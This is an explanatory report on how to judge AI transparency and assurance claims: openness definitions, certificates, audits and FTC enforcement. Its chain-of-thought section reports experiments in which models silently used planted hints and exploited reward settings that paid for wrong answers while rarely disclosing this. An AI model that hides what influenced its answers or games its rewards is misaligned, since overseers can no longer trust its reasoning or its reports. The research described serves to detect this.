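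The fall from 58 probably overstates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's website, explains that the researchers replaced the old indicators and raised the bar for several. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without those four, the average would have been

(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49

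Some of the decline in scores is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so a low score can partly reflect a company's unwillingness to submit one.

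### What a high score leaves open

The index measures what a company has published, and what it has published may not be true. The researchers can see that a company has stated how much energy it used for training, but they can't measure the energy. They also give credit for disclosing a practice whether or not the practice is good, so a developer that reveals it pays its data workers badly can earn the same point as one that reveals it pays them well.

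Every indicator counts equally, and twenty concern training data, so a company could disclose nothing about its data and still score 80. A publisher could not learn from that score whether the company had used its books.

A score also applies to a particular model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4. Both companies have since released several newer models.

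Releasing weights doesn't guarantee a good score. The five developers with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, but three of the five (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) finished in the bottom half.

### What "open source" requires

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a separate definition for AI. People must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. To make this possible, the developer has to release:

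- the parameters, which include the weights
- the complete code used to train and run the system
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The developer must describe every source of data and say where to obtain whatever is public or for sale, but it may withhold data it cannot legally share. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation gives medical AI as a reason. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, but it can describe them well enough for another hospital to build a similar dataset from its own. Some critics think this is too lenient and that a system deserves the name only if its data is fully accessible.

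Few well-known models meet even the lenient version. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the definition requires. The Open Source Initiative notes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence it approves, but a licence alone isn't enough to meet its AI definition.

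Some developers can support their claims of openness. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Pythia from EleutherAI and Google's T5 were among those that passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, gave OLMo the highest score, 89, when it launched its own openness index, because Ai2 releases the weights, data and training code under permissive terms.

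### Mistral Large 3 against the definition

The French company Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025. In its announcement, Mistral (2025) called the model "open weight" in some places and "open-source" in others, and promised "the transparency and control of open-source models".

The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page records what Mistral released. The index, which has support from the Dutch Research Council, rates models on their data, weights, code, documentation and licence.

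| What the definition asks for | What the index found for Large 3 |
|---|---|
| Parameters on open terms | Yes: weights for both the base and the finished model, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Training code | None found |
| Information on training data | None, for either pretraining or fine-tuning |

Large 3 therefore fails two of the three requirements. This conclusion applies the definition but isn't an official ruling, because the Open Source Initiative doesn't certify individual systems. The index also has at least one error, a link to the model card for Large 3 that leads to a model from another company, MiniMax. But the finding on data fits Mistral's policy, which Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes: "We do not communicate on our training datasets".

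Mistral's promise of control was sound. Apache 2.0 lets a customer run the model on its own servers, adapt it and sell the result, and Mistral can't take back downloaded copies. The promise of transparency was much weaker, since a customer could inspect the model's billions of weights but couldn't find out what text it was trained on.

Mistral has since replaced Large 3 with Large 4, which it describes more accurately but licenses on stricter terms. Mistral calls the new model "open weight" in the title of its release announcement. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a German report, the licence is a modified version of the permissive MIT licence and is free until a company sells hosting of the model. This restriction conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) less accurately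 called the model "open-source" in its headline on 6 October, when customers could only reach a preview through Mistral's servers. Mistral released the weights on 29 October.

### Who needs more than the weights

Many users don't mind if a release is only partly open. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, found that the forum's users judge openness by what they can do with a release, above all with the weights. It concludes that partly open releases still help people build things, and that critics who look only at formal definitions can miss this. A clinic that wants to keep patient notes on its own computers may need only the weights and a suitable licence.

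Access to a model's weights is not enough to determine what data it was trained on. A researcher can't rule out that the training data contained the test questions, and a newspaper can't tell whether the developer used its archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that an open-source licence may exempt a model from some reporting duties under the EU's AI Act, which gives developers a reason to use the term too loosely, a practice critics call "open-washing".

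"Open source" can also describe a part of a product that can't support the vendor's claim. Dingemanse (2025) criticised Proton, a privacy-focused internet company, for advertising its assistant Lumo as "fully open source, so anyone can verify that it's private and secure". Proton also said that Lumo used open-source language models but didn't name them. A year later, the European Open Source AI Index still listed Lumo's base model as "Undisclosed". Publishing an app's code lets experts see what the app sends to the company. It doesn't show what the company's servers do with users' messages, so a claim about privacy on the servers needs a separate audit.

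### Explanations of single decisions

A tool that explains its decisions may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An explanation can be unfaithful because it includes a factor that did not affect the prediction or omits one that did.

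Testers can check for both faults by changing the case and asking again. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models to be consistent with their own statements, describes a version of this test. The tester asks the model which factors were decisive, builds a new case in which those factors differ, and checks whether the model behaves as its explanation implies.

Suppose a lender's AI tool rejects an applicant and gives her low income of $30,000 as the reason. The lender can resubmit the application with an income of $60,000 and nothing else changed. If the tool still rejects it, income was not the deciding factor, or at least not the only one. The lender can then restore her income and change something the explanation never mentioned, such as her postcode. If the tool then approves the application, the explanation left out something important.

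A seller could run this test on a few hundred rejections and publish a result such as "In 500 rejected applications, correcting the stated reason changed the decision in 430." That result would strongly support a claim that the tool gives the real reasons for its decisions. The test is quick to run because the tool can process a second application in seconds. It works less well when an application has several problems that would each justify rejection, since correcting one leaves the others in place.

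### Visible reasoning and planted hints

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Buyers can easily take this text for a record of how the model reached its answer.

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
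3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the hint.
4. Count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

If a model switches its answer when given a hint, the hint probably affected the answer, so a faithful account should mention the hint. Some models change their answers at random, and researchers need to allow for that.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two experiments of this type, by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025). Turpin's team found that misleading cues lowered a model's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, while the explanations rarely mentioned the cues. Chen's team, at Anthropic, tested models built to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

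In another part of that work, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit this more than 99 percent of the time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

At these rates, a buyer learns little from finding no mention of an improper influence in the reasoning. Suppose a hint determines 200 out of 1,000 answers, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in only a quarter of those 200. That leaves 950 answers with no mention of the hint, of which 150, or about 16 percent, depended on it. Reading the reasoning and finding nothing wrong therefore lowers the chance of a hidden influence only from 20 to about 16 percent.

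Both experiments used models that are now old, so current rates may differ. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and that it is often poor even without planted hints. The rate also depends on the grader's standard. A grader who accepts any mention of the professor will report a higher rate of faithful reasoning than one who requires the model to say that the professor's view influenced it.

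Using a hint also takes almost no reasoning, so the model has little need to write about it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A long calculation is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a paragraph on why a candidate is "a good fit". Even a long calculation may include text that played no part in reaching the answer. The same review describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

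*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes three conditions that don't require a planted hint:

- sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer
- completeness: it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer
- necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by comparing its normal answer with the answers it gives when they block its access to the prompt or to that reasoning. If the model gives the same answer from the prompt alone, it may have written the reasoning to justify a conclusion it would have reached anyway. Such a justification can still be sufficient, meaning that anyone who read it would reach the same answer, so researchers also need to test whether the reasoning was necessary. These tests require access to the model's internals, so a customer can run them on open weights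 but usually not on a closed product.

Customers may not see a model's full reasoning. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and hid the original, giving competitive advantage as one reason. A summary can omit an influence that appears in the original. *Lie to Me* cites a study suggesting that a model's internal drafts may be more faithful than the output users see, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two differ in open-weight models.

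These findings undercut claims like "see exactly why the AI decided" and "full visibility into the model's thinking". The reasoning text still has some value, and a reviewer should take it seriously when it reveals a mistake or a plan to cheat. A seller can safely claim that its product "shows the text the model wrote before answering", and can claim more if it publishes the results of a hint test on the current version.

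### Three gaps in data-transparency rules

Lawmakers have started to require disclosure about training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, and the EU's AI Act requires a summary from providers of general-purpose models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules fail in three ways.

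The specification gap is the difference between a rule's purpose and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their data include personal information, but a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on her own data needs a way to submit her name or a document and get a yes or no. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this. An auditor would need a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represent the public fairly. Even the whole dataset wouldn't show whether the model is biased, because a developer can correct for skewed data in training or introduce bias despite good data.

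The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure with the food labels that inspired it. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped checking random samples. Between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

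Outsiders have difficulty catching false statements about training data. A model can learn from a book without reproducing it, so an outsider can't disprove a vendor's denial that it used the book by asking the model questions. Models have also reproduced passages that weren't in their training data, so even a word-for-word match doesn't prove that a model was trained on the text.

The penalties in California give developers little reason to be candid. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the state's general unfair competition law allows at most $2,500 per violation. By contrast, Anthropic settled a single copyright case for $1.5 billion. Unless courts count a great many violations, a developer with something to hide would risk far less by breaking the disclosure law than by complying with it. The EU's maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover makes breaking disclosure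 rules riskier, at least for large companies.

The impact gap remains even if disclosures are relevant and true. Readers may not understand them, as with the 50 forms that accompany US home loans. Readers may also have no better alternative, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. And companies may comply in ways that defeat the purpose. When US law began to require labels for sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because producers were unlikely to be punished for over-reporting. A developer could similarly list thousands of sources, or write "publicly available online content", and tell readers almost nothing.

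Most of the evidence for this last gap comes from food, loans and privacy notices. It shows how disclosure can fail, but not how often AI disclosure will fail. Shen and colleagues recommend a standard format, an agency with clear responsibility and enough money, and rules written for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can interpret the documents for everyone else.

### The case for disclosing less

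Disclosing some information would help attackers. The transparency index gives developers credit for disclosing how they protect their weights from theft. A general outline is harmless, but a detailed plan of the defences would help a thief. Releasing the weights carries another risk, because the developer can't recall them if someone removes the safeguards.

Trade secrets are a reasonable concern too. Developers often use similar methods and hardware, so one model can be better than another largely because of how its developer chose and cleaned the data. Shen and colleagues accept that even yes-or-no queries about training data are costly and could reveal how a company trains its models. They suggest research into ways to verify claims without exposing the data.

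These arguments justify withholding some items on the index's list, but they hardly apply to others. A company can report how much its training data overlapped with its tests without revealing how it built the model, and it has no good reason to hide its policy on how long it keeps customers' chats. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM's models don't compete with the most capable ones, so it probably has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Google.

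Readers have limited time, which is a good reason to keep documents short but not to withhold information. A school choosing a chatbot mainly needs to know whether the developer trains on pupils' conversations, how long it stores them, and how the product performed in tests with children of the same age. Those answers fit on one page. The developer can put the data sources and test methods in a longer document for researchers, who can warn the school if the short version is wrong.

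## Certificates and audit reports

Few buyers have the time or skill to read a developer's technical documents, so many ask for a certificate or an auditor's report. Both cover only what the auditor examined, and for most AI products that doesn't include how good the model's answers are.

### Who writes, who audits and who pays

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for managing AI, but they don't certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, such as BSI or DNV, which audits the company and decides whether it meets the standard. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent. The UK's accreditation body, UKAS, accredits BSI.

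The company pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditor. The customers who rely on the certificate usually pay neither, so they have little influence over how strict the audit is. A certifier that fails many applicants may lose business to a more lenient one. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifiers, describes payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality.

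Accreditation discourages lax certification, because a lax certifier can lose its accreditation. But certifiers can operate without accreditation. A buyer should therefore look for the accreditor's name on the certificate and check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, since a certifier may be accredited only for other standards.

### Four documents that buyers confuse

| Document | Who issues it | What it covers | Example |
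|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | A certification body | An organisation's procedures | ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security |
| Product certificate | A certification body, usually after tests | Whether a product meets a standard | A safety mark on a kettle |
| Attestation report | An accounting firm | Whether a company's controls are as it describes them | SOC 2 |
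| Declaration of conformity | The seller | Whether a product meets legal requirements | The declaration behind a CE mark |

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports, which mostly concern data security. A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the period and check whether the company closed their accounts promptly.

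A SOC 2 auditor issues an opinion rather than a certificate, though sellers often say they are "SOC 2 certified". The opinion can include reservations. A Type II report lists the auditor's tests and any failures, so a careful reader can learn more from it than from a one-page certificate. It does not cover whether a company's chatbot gives correct answers.

A declaration of conformity concerns the product itself, and the seller takes legal responsibility for it, though it may look like the weakest of the four because the seller is judging its own product.

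### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes that govern how an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. The auditor first reads the organisation's documents, including its AI policy, risk assessments and assessments of how its systems could affect people. On a second visit, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation does what the documents say. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

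The company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted from the 38 in the standard's annex and explains why it left out the others. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore have different controls. A buyer should ask for the scope and the statement, and check that the scope covers the product it wants.

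Suppose two sellers of hiring software each require a bias test before every release. One stops the release if an impact ratio falls below 0.9, and the other only if it falls below 0.6. Both can get the certificate if they run the test, record the result and follow their own rule, because the standard sets no metric or pass mark. An auditor might object that 0.6 doesn't fit the company's own assessment of the risks, but a buyer couldn't tell from the certificate which threshold the company used or what ratio the product achieved. The bias audits that New York City requires at least include a result.

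The auditor may also never see the code or the data. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company is withholding any confidential material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the company grants access. This process is reasonable for an audit of procedures, but a certificate doesn't imply that anyone outside the company has tested the model.

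### What the announcements said

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 under the headline description "ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI". Anthropic explained in the announcement that the certificate was for its AI management system, but someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that an auditor had found Claude responsible. Anthropic has since released many new models, and the yearly audits check how the company manages them without certifying each one.

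Amazon Web Services was more specific in November 2024, when it named four services that its certificate covered, so customers could see whether the certificate applied to the services they used. The certificate concerned how Amazon managed each service. A customer of Amazon Transcribe, one of the four, would need a separate figure for accuracy, because the certificate did not mean that the auditor had checked transcripts for mistakes.

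Both claims are much easier to defend than AssessFirst's "Certified bias-free", which attributes a property to the product.

The rules for certifiers address part of this problem. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling. A seller that puts "ISO 42001 certified" on a chatbot therefore contradicts its own certificate. The seller could accurately say, "BSI has certified the management system we use to develop this chatbot."

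The same document explains that a company can use its management certificate as part of a separate scheme for certifying products. ISO/IEC 17065 governs such schemes, and certifiers working under it can use the management audit as one input to the product certificate to avoid repeating work.

### Rules for the certifiers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it helps certifiers apply. Its main safeguard bars certifiers from advising clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, because they would then be auditing their own advice. Certifiers also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection", or outsource the certification work.

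An auditor must have at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. The auditor also needs 24 hours of relevant training, plus experience from at least ten audit days or three management-system audits. The audit team as a whole must understand the client's technology and industry.

An auditor with one year of AI work can judge whether a company followed its testing procedure, but may not notice that the procedure tests the wrong thing, for example by using a safety score that rises with general ability. Experienced lead auditors are also scarce because the field is so new. Until the end of 2027, ISO/IEC 42006 lets people lead audits if they have taken part in three information security audits instead of three AI management audits.

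The rules prevent a certifier from selling both advice and a certificate to the same client, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

### Why the certificate doesn't satisfy the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for particular AI systems, so a certificate for an organisation's procedures can't show that a system meets them. The provider of a high-risk system, such as hiring software, must meet requirements including those on data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and then assess whether the system conforms. For hiring software and most other high-risk uses on the Act's list, the provider does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices, may need an outside body to assess them.

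Under the EU AI Act, a system that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of these standards. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives and decide how much risk is acceptable, while the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage its AI carefully by its own criteria and still accept a risk that the Act doesn't allow.

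The EU has amended the AI Act to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, originally due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. Duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A seller of hiring software can fairly say that its ISO/IEC 42001 work is helping it prepare for the Act, but the certificate doesn't support a claim that the software complies.

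### The allegations against Delve

Everything above assumes that the auditor did the audit. In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security credentials, of faking much of that process. The accusations concern SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, which cover information security, so even a genuine report or certificate wouldn't show that an AI product was accurate, fair or safe.

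DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company Delve gave customers invented records of board meetings and tests, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review. It also alleged that almost all of Delve's recent customers went through two firms that signed without checking. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, DeepDelver found that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

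The author, who bought the service, says Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by security experts). Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. The author says that, in hindsight, there were many red flags.

The author says that the company, when it first logged in, could publish a "trust page" listing security measures it had not taken. The page mentioned a penetration test, but the company only ever ran an automated scan. The author also admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. This admission makes the account somewhat more believable, since it reflects badly on the accuser. If the account is accurate, Delve's customers share the blame.

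Delve denied the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It describes the pre-filled minutes and policies as templates for customers to edit, and says that similar wording is normal when companies adopt the same standard controls. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik blamed a cyberattack and a "coordinated smear campaign".

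The two sides agree on several facts, despite the tone of their statements. Delve accepts that it supplied pre-filled board minutes. It says that an attacker took its audit-tracking spreadsheet, which then appeared in the anonymous post. This implies that the leaked spreadsheet is genuine, though Delve says the posts take data out of context. Delve also says that customers get a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls.

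A company normally drafts the description of its own system. But if the draft already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions, as DeepDelver alleges, the audit would not have been independent. Delve didn't specify in its statement which parts the draft included.

The similarity of the reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because two companies with the same controls and no failures would get reports with much the same text. The reports should differ in the details of what the auditor checked at each company, such as which employees' accounts it sampled and when.

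### What has happened since

Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. The company said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and had stopped any automation that interacts with audits. It also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. By April, Delve was no longer part of Y Combinator, an early investor. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, called this a removal, while co-founder Selin Kocalar described it as "parting ways".

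None of this establishes that Delve fabricated evidence. A company might offer free audits because it knew the first ones were bad, or because a false story had alarmed its customers. In May, Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, still called the claims allegations, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them.

The repeat audits could provide better evidence if Delve or its customers published the results. If many customers failed, that would support the accusation that the first audits were worthless. If most passed, that would be weaker evidence in Delve's favor, because customers may have fixed their security since the first audits.

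IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may be liable themselves. Customers have few ways to learn in time that a report is flawed. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires firms in the AICPA's programme to have their work reviewed by another accounting firm only once every three years. A firm that signs ten SOC 2 reports a week would issue about 1,500 between reviews. The AICPA has given its reviewers guidance on the risks of SOC 2 work as volumes grow, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

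### How independent is the audit?

People usually describe an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects, for audits of AI agents:

- who controls the auditor
- whether the auditor's own AI tools share components with the system under audit
- who could have altered the evidence.

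For control, a company that reviews itself scores 0, and a second team in the same reporting line scores 1. A separate organisation that the company pays scores 2, and Ghanem and Al-Bander place most outside audits of algorithms today at this level. A score of 3 requires an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Suppose the company pays an outside firm (2), whose human reviewers share no AI components with the product (3) but rely on logs that the company could have edited (1). The audit gets a 1, and better reviewers wouldn't raise that grade until the firm got better evidence.

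The second respect is new to auditing. If an AI auditor uses the same underlying model as the product, it may miss the same faults. Suppose the product and the auditor each miss a fraction p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two checks each miss 10 percent of problems and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5 percent, and with a correlation of 1, the auditor's check adds nothing. Hiring more AI auditors of the same kind helps very little, because at a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is equivalent to at most two independent ones. The paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided the equivalent of roughly two independent votes.

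In the paper's model, a conventional internal audit of an agent finds 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumed inputs, including how often related models fail for the same reason, so it is not a measurement of real audits.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that high grades don't make an audit useful. An independent auditor with perfect evidence can still ask the wrong question. The evidence can also be genuine but incomplete. If a tool reads only the first part of a long log and stores a digital fingerprint of that part, the fingerprint can show only that nobody altered the part the tool read.

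### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies building the most capable models undergo much deeper audits than ISO/IEC 42001 involves. Outside experts would check the companies' safety and security claims using non-public information, including model internals, training processes and interviews with staff. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

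They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on what the company says | Proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More access, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller look at the whole organisation | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
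| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how strong the audit is, not how safe the developer is, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards were poor. If these audits become common, some seller will probably advertise "AAL-2" as though it were a safety grade, much as others now advertise ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer would need the auditor's conclusions as well as the level.

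The audits would look at the whole organisation because testing only the model can miss how the company handles it. For example, an auditor who inspected Anthropic's test environments might have found the configuration error behind its 2026 incidents.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. By contrast, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can stay valid while a company replaces every model it sells, if the company follows its procedures.

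The proposal's rules on independence go beyond those of ISO/IEC 42006. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. A public-interest body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as the US accounting regulator does for firms that audit listed companies. The proposal calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but doesn't settle on one.

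Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that might do or benefit from such audits, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. This overlap is hard to avoid when so few people have the expertise, and the paper lists their affiliations. Demand for audits could also grow faster than the supply of good auditors, which is a harder problem. The paper warns that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

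### Schemes that test the AI itself

AIUC-1 is the AI Underwriting Company's certification scheme for AI agents. It combines a review of a company's policies with repeated attempts to make the agent misbehave, so it comes closer to a product certificate than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The AI Underwriting Company also works with insurers to cover losses that agents cause. This gives it a reason to want honest tests, because undetected faults lead to claims, but it also has a reason to certify many customers.

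If an agent resisted 1,000 independent attacks, the rule of three would support a failure rate below about 0.3 percent for attacks of that kind. A buyer can work this out only if the certificate states how many attacks testers ran, how they chose them and how many succeeded.

METR and the UK's AI Security Institute also test the most capable models directly, as they did with Mythos 5.2 before its release. They publish findings on particular abilities and behaviours but don't certify the model as safe. This makes their reports harder to use as a seal of approval and probably more informative.

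### Do certificates improve conduct anyway?

Even if an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves nothing about a model, the standard arguably makes companies behave better. To get the certificate, a company has to put someone in charge of AI risk, consider how its systems could harm people and keep records of what it finds. A small firm that had never decided who could switch off a faulty model would probably be better run afterwards. The records would also help anyone who later investigated an accident.

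This is plausible, but hard to test by comparing certified companies with others, because careful companies may be more likely to apply. An audit can improve conduct only if companies believe they could fail it. Certification can also change a company's paperwork and little else. DeepDelver describes a company that adopted security policies it knew it wasn't following and still obtained its credentials.

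The best evidence that the design of an audit affects conduct comes from outside AI. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

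The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the way the auditors were paid. It also depended on a second inspector being able to repeat the chimney readings, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly checks whether a company followed its own procedures. A certifier could get closer to the Gujarat design by rerunning one of the company's recorded accuracy or bias tests on the current product and comparing the results.

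## What regulators have done about false AI claims

Certifiers work for the seller. Regulators don't, and they can demand a company's internal records, but they usually arrive after customers have paid.

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a sweep of five cases. Four involved allegedly deceptive claims about AI products or the money people could make with them, and the fifth involved a tool that could write fake reviews. Fleischaker (2026) writes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that the FTC began more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. Many of the recent cases concern claims made to businesses.

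### Cases about what a product does

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy | Date of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Scanners find all weapons and ignore harmless items | Missed weapons, alarms for laptops and binders | Evidence rules; some schools could cancel | December 2024 |
| IntelliVision | "Zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth | Evidence rules | January 2025 |
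| DoNotPay | A substitute for a human lawyer | No testing against human lawyers | $193,000, notice to subscribers, evidence rules | January 2025 |
| Workado | 98 percent accurate | Caught 53 percent of AI-written non-academic text | Evidence rules, notice to subscribers | August 2025 |
| Cox Media Group and two partners | AI targets adverts using conversations near smart devices | Resold email lists, no voice data | $930,000, ban on misrepresentation | August 2026 |

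The substantiation rule let the FTC pursue DoNotPay without proving that its chatbot gave bad legal advice. The agency alleged instead that the company had neither tested the chatbot against human lawyers nor hired any to check its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports. It had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and can't advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has the evidence.

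The FTC's case against Cox Media Group needed even less analysis. Cox sold small businesses a service called Active Listening, which supposedly picked up relevant conversations through people's devices and showed those people local adverts. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and didn't reliably reach the areas customers had chosen. Cox and the other companies involved also said that consumers had opted in, but they counted anyone who had accepted an app's mandatory terms of service. The FTC didn't consider that consent to listening inside people's homes. It also said the service would have broken the law if it had worked as advertised.

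Two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, faced an extra charge for giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, including sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. Many AI sellers put their own brand on another company's model. Under this theory, a supplier that writes misleading sales material for its resellers can be liable even to customers it never deals with.

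The FTC (2026) made the three orders final in August. Cox pays $880,000 and the other two firms pay $25,000 each. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the terms last 20 years. None of the firms admitted wrongdoing. They must keep any evidence that contradicts their claims for five years after last making them, along with records that suggest they are breaking the order. FTC staff may also pose as customers to check compliance.

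Enforcement came late for Cox's customers. PPC Land reports that the service ran from 2023 to mid-2024, so the companies had stopped selling it or mostly wound it down about two years before the proposed settlement.

### Cases about earnings

The FTC's other large group of cases concerns promises that customers would make money.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
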